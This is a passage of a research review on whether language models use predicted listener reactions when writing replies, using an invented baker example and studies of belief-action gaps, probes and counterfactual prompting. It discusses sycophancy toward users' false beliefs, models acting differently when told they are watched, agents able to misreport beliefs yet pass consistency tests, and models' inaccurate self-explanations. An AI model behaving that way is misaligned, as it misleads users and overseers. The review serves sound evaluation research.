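
A closer comparison for the baker's case would be to test whether a model that can tell a good reply from a bad one also writes the good one. In *How Hypocritical Is Your LLM judge?*, Sieker and Zarrieß (2026) made this comparison with 14 models. They call the model a listener when it evaluates a text and a speaker when it produces one. In this report, "listener" means the person who reads the reply, so "judge" and "writer" are clearer names for the model's two roles.

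One task uses questions with a false assumption, such as how old the current king of France is. To do well, the model must challenge the assumption in its own answer or recognise whether someone else's answer did. Another, in German, depends on small choices such as "the sun" rather than "a sun". In a third, the model either supplies a colour word that makes a conclusion follow from its premises or judges whether a finished conclusion follows.

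Many models were better judges than writers. On one set of false assumptions, Mistral-7B challenged 2% as a writer but assessed over 30% of answers correctly as a judge. Averages like these can't show whether the two skills go together on the same item, so Sieker and Zarrieß also computed a conditional difference:

$$\Delta_{\text{cond}} = P(\text{writes well} \mid \text{judges correctly}) - P(\text{writes well} \mid \text{judges wrongly})$$

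A large positive value means that the model tends to write well on exactly those items that it judges correctly. The results varied widely:

| Model and task | Writes well when it judges correctly | Writes well when it judges wrongly | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, false assumptions | 97.1% | 3.0% | 94.1 |
| LLaMA-8B, false assumptions | 5.8% | 22.2% | −16.4 |
| GPT-4o, logical conclusions | 91.7% | 13.5% | 78.1 |
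| GPT-4o, "the" or "a" and similar | 64.4% | 100.0% | −35.6 |
| GPT-5, "the" or "a" and similar | 100.0% | 100.0% | 0.0 |

GPT-4o's 94.1 points do not establish that good judgment guides its writing. Some false assumptions are more familiar than others, and a familiar one is easier to spot both when judging and when writing, so familiarity alone could explain the result. GPT-5's zero is also not evidence that judgment has no effect on its writing, because GPT-5 made the right choice every time, which left no variation for its judgments to predict.

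The roles also differ in what the model has to work out. In the false-assumption task, the judge's prompt states the false assumption, whereas the writer has to notice it without help. Some models ignored the required answer format, and Sieker and Zarrieß could interpret only 5% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's verdicts on logical conclusions. A low score as a judge may therefore be a poor measure of what a model could recognise.

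### When an action reveals more than the report

The studies so far count how often two answers agree. A stricter approach is to derive how a model should choose if it acts on the belief it reports. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) does this for medical decisions. A model reads a patient's details and reports the probability that the patient has a disease. In a separate conversation, it reads the same details and either diagnoses the disease, rules it out or declines to decide. The researchers know which patients have the disease.

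The argument has four steps:

1. A decision maker values each action according to how good it would be if the patient were ill and how good if the patient were well, and weights the two by its belief that the patient is ill.
2. The patient's details therefore affect the choice only through that belief. Two patients for whom the belief is the same have the same chance of each action.
3. If one of them receives a diagnosis and the other doesn't, the difference is due to chance, and chance does not favour the patient who is really ill.
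4. Once we know the belief, the action therefore tells us nothing more about who is ill.

The condition is that the action *a* is independent of the true state θ given the belief *p*, written *a* ⊥ θ | *p*. If the reported probability fails this condition, it cannot be the belief the model acted on.

Suppose a model reports, for each of 100 bakers, a 50% chance that blunt words would hurt them. It writes gently to 50 bakers, 35 of whom would be hurt by blunt words, and bluntly to the other 50, 15 of whom would be. The reports are accurate on average, because blunt words would hurt 50 of the 100 bakers. But the model's replies separate a group with a 70% risk from a group with a 30% risk, even though it reported the same risk for everyone. Something the model left out of its reports therefore influenced its choice of words.

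A habit of writing softly to nervous people would produce the same pattern as a more accurate hidden prediction if nervous people are hurt more often. The test assumes that the value of an action depends only on the action and the true state, and a habit triggered by nervousness breaks this assumption. Yamin and colleagues acknowledge that no observation could separate an agent that has extra information about the state from one whose preferences happen to vary with it. They chose to count both as part of the belief.

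Independence alone is too easy to satisfy. An agent that reports random numbers and takes random actions passes, since its actions reveal nothing about anyone. Yamin and colleagues therefore add a condition called monotonicity. As the reported probability of illness rises, the agent's choices must shift towards actions that are worth relatively more when the patient is ill:

$$\sum_a q_a(p)\,d_a \;\le\; \sum_a q_a(p')\,d_a \quad \text{whenever } p < p'$$

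Here *q_a(p)* is the chance of action *a* at reported probability *p*, and *d_a* is how much better the action is for an ill patient than for a healthy one. The researchers don't need to know *d_a*. They sort the reports into five bins and search for values of *d_a* that would make the sum rise from each bin to the next. If none exist, the reported probability does not guide the choices in any consistent direction.

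Yamin and colleagues prove that these two conditions are the only ones that can be tested without looking inside the model or assuming what it values. If both hold, some nearly rational decision maker with exactly the reported beliefs would produce the same data. "Nearly rational" is used broadly here to include agents that choose partly at random or lean towards a default action.

The researchers tested GPT-5 at two levels of reasoning effort, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama-4 Scout on four tasks: heart disease, diabetes, fever in children, and crying in children. All 16 combinations of model and task failed the independence test, so the actions always carried some information that the reports lacked. To measure how much, the researchers predicted each patient's true state from the report alone and then from the report and the action together. Adding the action reduced the prediction error by an average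 of 15% for Llama but only about 5% for DeepSeek-R1 and for GPT-5 at high effort. Only Llama on the fever task clearly violated monotonicity. Of the other combinations, nine showed a clear upward shift and six were compatible with a flat or rising pattern.

For the stronger models, the reported probability was a good but incomplete summary of what guided the decision. Yamin and colleagues say that passing the test is closer to failing to refute the reported belief than to proving that the model holds it. A sophisticated agent that deliberately misreported its beliefs could also pass.

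To apply the method to listeners, researchers would need a hidden state that the model's output doesn't change. Whether a patient has the disease is such a state, but the baker's reaction depends on what the model writes. Her disposition would be suitable, such as whether a particular blunt sentence would hurt her. Researchers would then need to know this for many real or simulated listeners, including those who never received the sentence.

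### Choosing the best response to one's own prediction

If the researcher knows the model's goal, a more direct check is to compare the model's action with the best response to its own prediction, whether or not that prediction is correct. In game theory, an action is a best response if no other action would do better, given what the player expects.

Zhang and Sarkar (2026) distinguish this kind of consistency from accuracy in *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs*. In one of their games, two players each ask for between 50 and 70 points and receive what they ask for. A player who asks for exactly 2 less than the other gets a bonus of 24, and one who asks for exactly 1 less gets 8. A player who expects the other to ask for 70 should ask for 68, which earns 92 if the prediction is right. A player who expects 68 should ask for 66, and so on. Each extra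 step of reasoning about what the other player thinks leads to a different number, so a player's request shows how many steps they took.

Another model read the players' written reasoning and extracted the move each player expected from its opponent. When the prompt described how deeply the opponent reasons, the four models' stated expectations and their actions matched closely at almost every depth, even when both were wrong. Claude Sonnet 4.6 made the correct request in 49% of trials of this game but came within one step in 99%. It was responding correctly to an opponent whose depth of reasoning it had underestimated by one step.

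The models' choices were sometimes inconsistent with their predictions when they had to infer the opponent's depth from 30 past moves. At the greatest depth, they identified the opponent almost perfectly, but in 64 of 80 trials they asked for 70 when the best request was 50. Each of these choices fails a yes-or-no check, even though asking for 70 earned only 4 points less than asking for 50 would have (70 instead of 74).

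Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, measure the cost of such mistakes. Let *b* be the model's belief about the state of the world, *v* the value of an action in a given state, and *a* the action it took. The belief-action gap is the expected value that it gave up:

$$R = \max_{a'} \mathbb{E}_b[v(a')] - \mathbb{E}_b[v(a)]$$

Suppose the model predicts a 70% chance that a blunt reply would hurt the baker. A blunt reply is worth 10 if she takes it well and 0 if it hurts her, and a gentle reply is worth 6 either way. The blunt reply has an expected value of 0.3 × 10 = 3, so a model that writes bluntly has a gap of 6 − 3 = 3.

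The measure separates this loss from the loss due to uncertainty. If the model knew how the baker would react, it could be blunt when she would take it well and gentle otherwise, for an expected value of 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 6 = 7.2. Without that knowledge, the best it can expect is 6, so the loss due to uncertainty is 1.2. The total regret of a blunt reply is 7.2 − 3 = 4.2, the sum of the belief-action gap and the loss due to uncertainty. A model that writes gently still loses 1.2 to uncertainty, but its belief-action gap is zero.

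Okcu and colleagues applied the measure to gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, as it moved through a small maze with a key and a locked door. They used probes to decode its beliefs about its position, the key and the door, and estimated the values from its moves. Over 3,194 decisions, the average gap was 0.467 when they forced a move before the model had reasoned and 0.268 after it had. The moves therefore became more consistent with the decoded beliefs, but the beliefs became less precise. For positions not in the probe's training data, it identified the exact location 34.8% of the time before reasoning and 13.1% after.

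Part of the improvement may come from the method. The estimated values correctly predicted 29.2% of new moves before reasoning and 45.2% after, compared with 25% for guessing among four directions. Values that barely predict a model's moves will make those moves look inconsistent, whatever the model believes. Researchers would face the same problem with the baker, because they would have to infer how much a model values honesty and kindness from the same replies they want to explain.

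Okcu and colleagues also tracked the model's preferred move as it reasoned and repeatedly asked it for six facts about its situation. The preferred move changed 682 times, but only 14 of those changes coincided with at least one of the six answers becoming correct or incorrect. In three cases, the model correctly answered that a wall blocked its way and then walked into it.

Interventions at this stage had very different effects. When the model was still undecided, adding a sentence to its written reasoning that recommended its second choice almost always switched its preference. The researchers also edited the activations at a point where they could read off how decided the model was. Adding a direction linked to another move produced that move in 3.6% of cases, the same rate as adding a random direction. Being able to decode information about a decision at some point in a network therefore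 doesn't guarantee that a researcher can control the decision there.

### Reading opponents in three games

In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) combine several of these checks. They decoded beliefs from three open models (Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B), asked the models to state their beliefs, changed the beliefs inside the network, and calculated how well the models would have done by acting on them.

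They played three games:

- In repeated matrix games, two players choose A or B in each round and receive points from a table that both can see. The opponent picks A with a fixed probability, which the model has to infer from past rounds.
- In an enlarged version of Kuhn poker, three players each hold one card from a deck of 20 and bet on who has the highest. The hidden facts are the other players' cards.
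- In The Chameleon, every player but one knows a secret word. Each gives a one-word clue, and then they vote on who doesn't know it. The hidden facts are the word and the identity of the ignorant player.

The researchers used a probe to read the hidden fact from the model's middle layers just before it chose its move. In a separate test, they asked the model to state the same fact in words. The probes were more accurate than the model's answers for four of the five quantities tested. The exception was the secret word, for which the researchers had to use a cruder readout. Relying only on the model's answers may therefore lead a researcher to underestimate what it has inferred.

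A probe could also be doing the inference itself. To check, Sobotka and colleagues trained the same kind of simple predictor directly on the record of the game. It did nearly as well as the probe only for the opponent's strategy, which requires little more than counting past moves. For quantities that need more calculation, such as the equilibrium strategies of a matrix game, it stayed near chance, which suggests that the network had computed them.

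To test whether the decoded information affects the model's moves, they pushed the activations along the probe's direction towards a different opponent strategy. They then compared the resulting moves with those the model makes when it really faces such an opponent. In matrix games, the intervention brought the moves closer to this target in about 70% of trials (chance is 50%). In poker, the result for gpt-oss was at chance. The result was also at chance in The Chameleon, probably because the crude readout for the secret word made a poor direction for steering. The matrix-game result is evidence that the decoded belief causally affects the move, but the effect is weak and unreliable.

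Sobotka and colleagues then calculated what the model would have earned in the matrix games if it had played the best response to its own decoded belief. This strategy would have beaten the model's actual play in about 95% of games. Using Llama's decoded beliefs this way would have achieved 96.2% of the improvement available to a player who knew the opponent's true strategy. Llama's actual play covered only 34.4% of the distance between random and optimal play. The model also did worse than it would have by playing the best response to the beliefs it stated in words.

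These figures show that the models contained enough information for much better play when they chose their moves. They don't establish that the models held an accurate belief and ignored it, because the calculation uses the opponent's strategy, the one quantity that a simple count of past moves nearly recovers. Sobotka and colleagues make the same limited claim, and leave open whether the models choose actions using a richer representation, of which the probe found only a part.

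Something other than the belief clearly influenced the moves. The models often gave the best response a probability above 0.9 when it was labelled A, but a lower and widely varying probability when it was labelled B. Swapping the labels showed that the preference followed the letter, not the order of the options. Writing the decoded belief into the prompt reduced this bias and changed the moves considerably, but didn't reliably raise the payoff.

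Another result suggests that the models may sometimes have chosen actions directly from the record of past moves, without first forming a belief about the opponent. In some games, the prompt described two possible types of opponent, and the model had to work out which it faced. In the hardest version, where the types differed only in their own payoffs, probes could barely decode the type. Yet the larger models chose the best response more often there than in the easier versions. In the baker example, the equivalent would be a reply that depends directly on her message, without a prediction in between.

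The gap is smaller in newer commercial models. For GPT-5.4 mini, it largely disappeared in games with two actions but returned in games with three. Sobotka and colleagues had no access to the model's activations, so they could compare its play only with its stated beliefs.

An opponent's hidden state, such as a card, is similar to a listener's reaction, but it is already fixed when the model decides, and no bet will change it. The baker's reaction comes only after she reads the reply, and it depends on the wording. In The Chameleon, the other players do react to the model's clue when they vote, but the probes decoded the secret word and the ignorant player's identity, not the votes that each possible clue would attract.

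### Why a match does not prove use

A model could pass all these checks for the baker without using its predictions. For example, her nervousness may be a common cause of the prediction of hurt and the gentle reply, as in the invented rule model.

The model might also produce the prediction to fit the reply. If a researcher asks how the baker will feel after the model has written to her, the model can read its own gentle words and give an answer that justifies them. Asking in a separate conversation prevents this. When the prediction is part of the model's written reasoning, the order of the text does not reliably show whether the prediction came before the choice. In the maze experiment, the model's preferred move typically settled about halfway through its reasoning. In the 753 decisions where the text stated a choice at an identifiable point, the preference had almost always settled earlier,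 by a median of 523 tokens. Considerations that appear between those two points may describe a decision the model had already made. For this reason, Zhang and Sarkar claim only that their models' stated expectations and moves are consistent, not that one causes the other.

A third possibility is that a formula for a speaker who predicts the listener's reaction also fits a model that makes no such prediction. Murthy and colleagues fitted the polite-speech formula, which has a term for the listener's feelings, to language models' word choices. A large weight on that term means that the model chooses words as a considerate speaker would. Researchers can use these weights to compare how different models trade honesty against kindness. But the weights are estimated from the choices alone, and a model can make the same choices out of habit, without predicting how the listener will react.

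The invented models show that a formula can fit a model's replies perfectly and still be wrong about what caused them. Suppose a researcher observes the rule model with typical sensitive and insensitive listeners, and fits the forecasting model's formula to its replies to estimate the lean towards bluntness *b* and the weight λ on predicted reactions. For the insensitive listener, the predicted reactions are equal and the log-odds are 0.5, so the estimate of *b* is 0.5. For the sensitive listener, the reactions differ by −0.6 and the log-odds are −0.7, so the estimate of λ is 2. The formula fits perfectly and both estimates match the forecasting model's values, but the rule model's true λ is 0. More data of the same kind would only make the researcher more confident in the wrong answer. Only unusual listeners, such as a sensitive baker who prefers bluntness, would reveal the error.

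### Why a mismatch does not prove disuse

A model may also fail the checks even though it uses its predictions, for instance because it has goals the researcher doesn't know about. Suppose it predicts that the word "dry" will hurt the baker but writes it anyway, because she has a competition on Saturday and needs to know. A researcher who assumes the model wants to please the baker would count this as a belief-action gap.

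In the invented formula, such a model has a strong lean towards bluntness, say *b* = 3, and the same weight of 2 on predicted reactions. With the nervous baker, its log-odds of replying bluntly are 3 − 1.2 = 1.8, so it writes bluntly 86% of the time. If it ignored her predicted reaction, the figure would be 95%. The prediction therefore affects the output, even though the model usually writes the reply it predicts she will like less.

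Games avoid this problem because their prompts include the payoffs and the players' goal of maximising them. Yamin and colleagues avoid it by making no assumption about which outcomes the model prefers. As a result, their monotonicity test cannot distinguish a model that chooses words to comfort people from one that chooses words to upset them, because both models' choices shift steadily with the prediction.

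The risk a model reports may also be a poor measure of the risk it predicted. In the example of the 100 bakers, the model could have estimated a 70% risk for half of them and a 30% risk for the rest, used those estimates to write each reply, and then cautiously reported 50% for everyone. The model would fail the independence test even though its predictions had determined every reply. The failures in all 16 medical combinations therefore show that the reported numbers are incomplete, but a model that relies heavily on predictions it doesn't fully report could fail in the same way.

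Correcting the reported probabilities afterwards has limited benefit. Yamin and colleagues recalibrated them to match how often patients were actually ill, and the independence test still failed. Recalibration can correct consistently exaggerated probabilities, but it cannot distinguish between two patients to whom the model gave the same number. Asking repeatedly and averaging the answers would reduce random noise, but would not help if the model gives the same cautious estimate every time.

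## Changing the listener described in the prompt

A match between a model's predictions and its choices is hard to interpret partly because the experimenter hasn't changed anything in the conversation. The experimenter can change the listener and keep the task the same, as Horton and Keysar did with their triangles. For example, the model receives the same taster's notes twice, once with a question from a nervous baker and once with a question from a calm one, and the experimenter compares the replies. Changing one factor in the prompt and measuring how the output changes is called counterfactual prompting. A model's replies vary even when the prompt doesn't, so the experimenter needs to collect many replies to each version. The experimenter should also decide beforehand what to measure, such as how often the word "dry" appears.

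### What to change about the listener

One option is to change what the listener knows. The model can tell a professional baker that the crumb is tight, but a beginner may need to hear that the inside of the cake is too dense. *Talking to...uh...um...Machines* (2025), which concerns people speaking to computers, calls speech that isn't tailored to the listener in this way egocentric. If a model explains "crumb" only to the beginner, it has used what the prompt says about her knowledge. It may have predicted that she would be confused, or it may just write plainly to beginners.

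Changing the listener's feelings tests predicted hurt more directly. But her temperament and likely reaction usually change together, so the swap can't distinguish the forecasting model from the rule model.

Removing the baker as a reader changes her likely reaction but not her temperament. Suppose we keep the nervous baker's message in the prompt but add that the reply will go into a file that nobody opens. The reply can't hurt anyone, so the predicted reactions to bluntness and gentleness become equal. The forecasting model then becomes blunter, as it did in the earlier case where she was sure to be content either way. The rule model doesn't, because the baker is still nervous.

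With a real model, either result would leave some doubt. A model that turns blunt may have learned another habit, writing private notes more bluntly than letters, or it may treat the sentence about the file as permission to drop the courtesies. A model that stays gentle may have ignored the sentence or treated it as untrue.

### Answers that the user will not see

Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, ran a no-reader test on factual sycophancy, a model's tendency to endorse a user's false belief. They gave two OpenAI models (GPT-5.6 Luna and Terra) and two Anthropic models (Claude Sonnet 5 and Opus 5) multiple-choice questions that the models could answer correctly, along with a user's claim that a particular wrong answer was right. The prompt told the model either that the user would see its answer and might respond, or that only an independent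 grader would see it.

The user's claim pulled the answers towards the wrong option by a similar amount in both conditions. Shapira and colleagues also checked that the models could identify who would see the answer and used that information when it mattered, so the similarity is unlikely to be due to the models ignoring the listener.

Their other experiments suggest that the models treat the claim as evidence. The same false claim swayed the models far more often when the prompt attributed it to an apparently credible source than when it came from the user, and it had more influence when the prompt described the source as more accurate. However, an unsupported claim had more influence when it came from the user than when it came from a neutral third party.

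This is good evidence that the models were not giving in because they expected the user to see and like the answer. It doesn't rule out a habit of deferring to users, which could have come from training on human approval and would persist when no human is reading. The prompts in both conditions also told the model that its score depended only on correctness, which may have weakened a motive to please that remains in ordinary conversations. The test also used multiple-choice answers, which have no tone, while the baker's case is about wording, which a predicted reaction could affect much more.

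*AI Knows When It's Being Watched* (Covas and Hidalgo Toledo, 2026) reports an experiment on wording. It ran 100 debates among copies of GPT-5.2 about whether AI is conscious, 20 under each of five system prompts (standing instructions that come before the conversation). Two of the prompts said that no one was observing the debate, but one of these named university researchers as the intended audience. Messages averaged 1,239 characters under that prompt and 1,198 under the other. The difference is only 3%, but it is far too consistent to be chance.

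The experimenters also measured how much the variety of the vocabulary grew during a debate. The only significant difference between conditions was that it grew more under observation by researchers than with the unobserving audience. Covas and Hidalgo Toledo also infer that human observers affect the model more than an automated one, but the automated condition didn't differ significantly from any other on this measure.

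Each condition used a single system prompt, so the extra length could come from the audience or from the particular wording used to introduce it. Repeating four of the conditions with the same prompts gave nearly identical averages. This shows that those prompts have stable effects, but it can't separate the effect of the audience from that of the wording.

### Every edit changes more than one thing

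Rewording a prompt can change a model's answer even when the meaning stays the same. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *Compared to What?*, using 919 cases from MedQA, a set of multiple-choice medical questions, and leaving out those where the patient's gender matters clinically. A model with 8 billion parameters changed its answer in 14.9% of cases when they swapped all the gendered words, and in 14.1% when they reworded a sentence without changing its meaning. Chance could easily produce that difference, so the 14.9% figure alone doesn't show gender bias. For a model with 70 billion parameters, the figures were 7.4% and 6.0%, a small but statistically significant difference.

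An experimenter can change the patient's gender in a prompt only by changing words, and every word brings its own associations and grammar. Yang and colleagues borrow a term from causal inference and call such an edit a compound treatment, because it combines the factor of interest with the text that carries it. "The effect of gender" would have a single value only if every way of writing the change had the same effect on the output. Statisticians call this assumption treatment variation irrelevance, and it does not hold for language models.

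"She is nervous", "she is anxious about Saturday" and "she nearly didn't send this" all make the baker nervous, but they may affect the reply differently. Sometimes a message obviously combines the listener's emotional state with other information. In a prompt from *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Hase and Potts, 2026), a desperate user will lose their job unless they get an explanation by the afternoon, and the same message gives the answer their boss expects. Deleting the message removes both the distress and the suggested answer. That suits the prompt's original purpose of planting a suggested answer, but it wouldn't isolate the effect of distress.

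Other bundles are harder to foresee. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested how well six models could identify the age of a text's author. Adding an institutional framing cut Claude Fable 5's accuracy from 94% to 69%, probably because the model took a description of the setting as a claim about the people in it. A neutral label, used as a control, had a significant effect on only one model, GPT-4o, in a small sample. This suggests that Fable 5's accuracy probably fell because of what the framing implied rather than because a label was added.

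### Paraphrases as a baseline

Yang and colleagues list three ways to deal with compound treatments. An experimenter can specify the edit so precisely that the remaining variation no longer matters, show that the effect is stable across many wordings, or find conditions under which an average across wordings is still meaningful. They use the third and compare the targeted edit with a baseline edit that changes the prompt but keeps its meaning.

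The targeted edit and the control paraphrase should change about the same amount of text. Yang and colleagues count the share of tokens that the targeted edit changes, then have another model paraphrase the original prompt, with up to 50 attempts to match that share. When they raised the share of reworded tokens from 5% to 60%, Llama 3.1 8B changed its answers more often, from 6% to 14% on one question and from 5% to 13% on another. An experimenter who changed one word about the baker and used a rewritten paragraph as the control could therefore miss a real listener effect. An experimenter who added a long description of her anxiety and changed only one word in the control would overestimate the effect.

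They used this baseline to re-examine MedPerturb, a benchmark whose creators had reported that gender and writing style influence models' medical advice. It contains 100 patient descriptions, each with three yes-or-no questions, such as whether the patient should visit a clinic. The edits swap the patient's gender, remove it, add uncertain phrases such as "maybe", or add colourful language such as exclamations. Four edits, three questions, five measures and two sizes of Llama 3.1 gave 120 tests. After a correction for running many tests, only five showed a significantly larger effect than paraphrasing, all of them with colourful language and the smaller model.

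The uncertain phrases are the closest match here to the baker's hesitant message, and their effect was indistinguishable from that of paraphrasing. However, the comparison was imprecise because these style edits often rewrote more than half of the text, and most of the paraphrases meant to match such large edits changed fewer tokens than intended. This made the baseline too easy to exceed, which can't explain the null results but may have helped the colourful edits reach significance.

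An edit's effect should be compared with the effect of paraphrasing as well as with the model's ordinary randomness. Yang and colleagues also drew ten answers to each unedited prompt and ten to each edited one. In 14 of 24 combinations of edit, question and model, the edit changed the answers more than repeated sampling did, but in 12 of those 14 its effect could not be distinguished from that of paraphrasing. The two checks use different statistics, so paraphrasing may not account for the whole drop from 14 to 2.

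Other published findings shrank in the same way. An older study found racial differences in the pain treatment that GPT-2 recommended. In a replication, five comparisons between groups were significant, but for four of them the matching paraphrase also had a significant effect. In a benchmark of decisions about people of different ages, races and genders, none of the 14 contrasts exceeded the baseline.

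A test this strict might be unable to detect any effect. To check, Yang and colleagues swapped the patient's gender and then asked whether the patient was male. The answer changed in 87% of cases for the smaller model and 96% for the larger, far above the baseline. Adding a year to the patient's age had almost no effect on the answer, as expected.

A factor may have an effect even if it doesn't beat the baseline. A paraphrase can shift the meaning slightly, especially in a medical description, which makes the baseline harder to beat. With only 100 descriptions, the tests could also miss small effects.

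### Measuring more than changed answers

The proportion of answers that change, or flip rate, misses any shift that doesn't alter the final choice. If the probability of "yes" falls from 95% to 85%, the answer is still "yes". Yang and colleagues therefore also compare the full probabilities, prompt by prompt. One of their measures is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. Let *P* and *Q* be the model's probabilities before and after the edit, and *M* their average:

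$$\mathrm{JSD}(P,Q)=\tfrac12\sum_k P(k)\log_2\frac{P(k)}{M(k)}+\tfrac12\sum_k Q(k)\log_2\frac{Q(k)}{M(k)}$$

The result is 0 if the probabilities are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. For the fall from 95% to 85%, it is about 0.02. Each prompt gives one divergence for the targeted edit and another for its paraphrase, and the test is whether the first is larger on average. Because the two come from the same prompt, differences between easy and hard cases cancel out.

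In simulations where Yang and colleagues set the true effect, divergence usually detected moderate effects, while the flip rate hardly did better than chance. The difference was greatest when almost all the answers were the same. If a model answers "yes" for 99 of 100 patients, few of its answers are close to flipping, so its confidence can shift a lot while few answers change.

Divergence has no sign, so it can't distinguish an edit that consistently makes replies gentler from one that pushes them about at random. For that, Yang and colleagues use a regression:

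$$\Delta_i = \beta\, d_i + \varepsilon_i$$

Here Δ is the change in the log-odds of one answer for prompt *i*, *d* is +1 or −1 depending on the direction of the swap, and ε is the change due to other causes. β is the average shift in the direction of the swap. Averaging over prompts largely cancels random shifts, so β mainly reflects consistent ones.

One study asked two Qwen3 models for the profession of each person in 4,472 biographies of professors and nurses. Swapping a biography from male to female lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about 0.5, a shift that chance could not plausibly explain. Yet for the larger model, the swap changed the answer only 0.7 percentage points more often than paraphrasing did. The log-odds had a standard deviation of about 15 to 20 across biographies, so a shift of 0.5 rarely changed the answer, and counting changed answers made a real gender bias look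 negligible.

### A listener swap with invented numbers

The same procedure works for the baker. In an invented example, an experimenter prepares 200 sets of taster's notes, for cakes that range from superb to inedible. Half the prompts describe a nervous baker and half a calm one. The model chooses between a blunt sentence and a gentle one, and the experimenter records the probability of each. Every prompt also appears in two edited versions, one with the other kind of baker and one with a paraphrase of the same size.

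| Measure | Listener swap | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| Choices that change | 14% | 10% |
| Average divergence | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| Average change in log-odds of bluntness, counted in the direction of the nervous baker | −1.2 | 0.0 |

The flip rates differ by 8 choices out of 200, which could well be chance. The last row is much more informative. A typical paraphrase moves the log-odds by about 1, but these shifts go up and down and average out to zero, whereas swapping in a nervous baker consistently lowers the log-odds of bluntness. If the individual shifts have a standard deviation of 1.25, the standard error of their average is 1.25/√200, or about 0.09, so a shift of −1.2 is more than 13 standard errors from zero.

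Paraphrasing the prompt without changing the baker's temperament doesn't rule out every alternative explanation. The experimenter should also word the temperament swap in several ways, since a single phrase could cause the whole effect. Adding an irrelevant fact about the baker, such as that she is left-handed, would check whether any personal detail makes the model gentler.

Forcing a choice between two sentences makes the measurement easy but unnatural. As Yang and colleagues point out, their divergence measures require next-token probabilities, which aren't meaningful for open-ended text and aren't available for some commercial models. An experimenter could instead score full replies for gentleness, average the scores for each prompt and run the same regression on the averages. The result would also depend on the scorer.

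### Experiments on real conversations

A researcher who changes the listener in a prompt has already guessed that the listener matters. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) instead starts with a surprising behaviour and searches for its cause. Its automated system, CHIVE, mostly uses real conversations between people and chatbots. It samples 30 responses to each prompt, and an investigating model, Claude Opus 4.6, picks out a behaviour that is unexpected but common. The investigator then edits the prompt in 10 to 15 ways, collects 30 new responses to each version and measures how often the behaviour still occurs.

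For example, when Gemma 3, a Google model, described code that generates random numbers, it got their range wrong in 26 of 30 responses. The code called its two inputs "max" and "min", although they didn't set the maximum and minimum. When the investigator renamed them "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30 responses. Removing all the surrounding code made almost no difference, which ruled out that code as the cause.

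In another case, a model turned a light comedy into a story of psychological decline because the prompt contained the phrase "I'm hooked on being accepted". With "I love being accepted", the story remained a comedy. A researcher describing a listener's feelings might well have treated the two phrases as paraphrases.

Karvonen and colleagues turned the experiments into claims that a given edit would change a given behaviour. They counted a claim as true if the edit had changed the frequency of the behaviour by at least 50 percentage points, and as false if it had changed it by no more than 15. Three filters then removed unsuitable claims:

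- The explanation had to name a concrete mechanism, not a vague association.
- The effect had to recur when an agent carried out the edit again from a description of its intent, so that it didn't depend on the exact wording. About 90% of claims passed.
- The edit had to change a single factor. About 90% passed this filter too.

For Gemma, the number of claims fell from 4,433 to 1,294, mostly because of the first filter and the accompanying balancing of true and false claims. The second filter is a version of Yang and colleagues' suggestion to vary the wording, and would suit listener swaps well. CHIVE's thresholds would suit them poorly, because a shift of half a unit in log-odds changes a probability by at most 12 or 13 percentage points, which CHIVE would count as no effect.

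The claims can be used to test how well explanations predict an edit's effects. Claude Opus 4.8, reading only the conversation and the proposed edit, scored 0.81. This score is the chance that it rates a randomly chosen true claim as more likely than a randomly chosen false one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Access to any of three tools that describe a model's internal activations did not improve the score. One tool translates activations into sentences. Those sentences often mentioned both the edited feature and the behaviour, but they stated that one caused the other for only 0.6% of the true claims.

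Karvonen and colleagues asked two models to explain their behavior and gave the explanations to other models that had to predict the effects of edits. The explanations didn't help. After the two models were trained on CHIVE's findings, their explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because the explanations were specific, confident and often wrong.

In one experiment, users gave their opinion on whether the writer of a post had behaved badly, and the models then gave verdicts that agreed with the user. Deleting the opinion would have changed the verdict in half of the cases and made little difference in the other half. When the researchers asked Opus 4.8 to explain the verdicts, it attributed all of them to the user's opinion. Only deleting the opinion shows whether it affected a verdict, because it is easy to believe that a model was trying to please the user, whether or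 not it was.

### When a description works as an instruction

Even if swapping a calm baker for a nervous one has a larger effect than a paraphrase, in a consistent direction and across new wordings, the model may have treated the description as an implied instruction. People rarely mention that a reader is easily hurt unless they want the writer to be careful, so a model trained to follow instructions may respond to "she is easily hurt" as it would to "be gentle". It would then write gently without estimating how she would react to either sentence.

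Paraphrase baselines can't detect this, because the instruction is part of what a description like "she is easily hurt" conveys, so every good paraphrase conveys it too.

An experimenter could compare the description of the baker with a direct instruction. In some of their cake experiments, Murthy and colleagues used system prompts that stated the goal outright, for example that the assistant "wants to make someone feel good, rather than give informative feedback". One version of the test would include such an instruction but no description of the baker, and another would include the description but no instruction. If the description makes the model avoid one particular word while the instruction makes the whole reply gentler, a general request for gentleness can't explain the description's effect. If both produce the same replies, the experiment can't show whether the model treated the description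 as an implied instruction or used it to predict the baker's reactions, since a model that predicted her reactions might also write gently throughout.

Another remedy is to show the listener's state through behaviour. The baker apologises twice and leaves a sentence unfinished instead of saying that she is nervous. This removes the explicit label, but it gives the model a style to copy. *Do language models accommodate their users?* (2025) measured how far models' replies converge on the user's language. On one measure, where a lower score means more reuse of the user's words, human replies scored 0.76 and a random baseline 0.79. The chat version of Llama 3 8B scored 0.73 and the version without chat training 0.68, so both reused more than people did. The chat version of Gemma 3 12B was at the human level. A model could therefore reply softly to a hesitant message just by copying its style.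 Reporting the behaviour in neutral prose avoids this ("after the last competition she didn't bake for a month"), but a cooperative reader could still take it as a hint.

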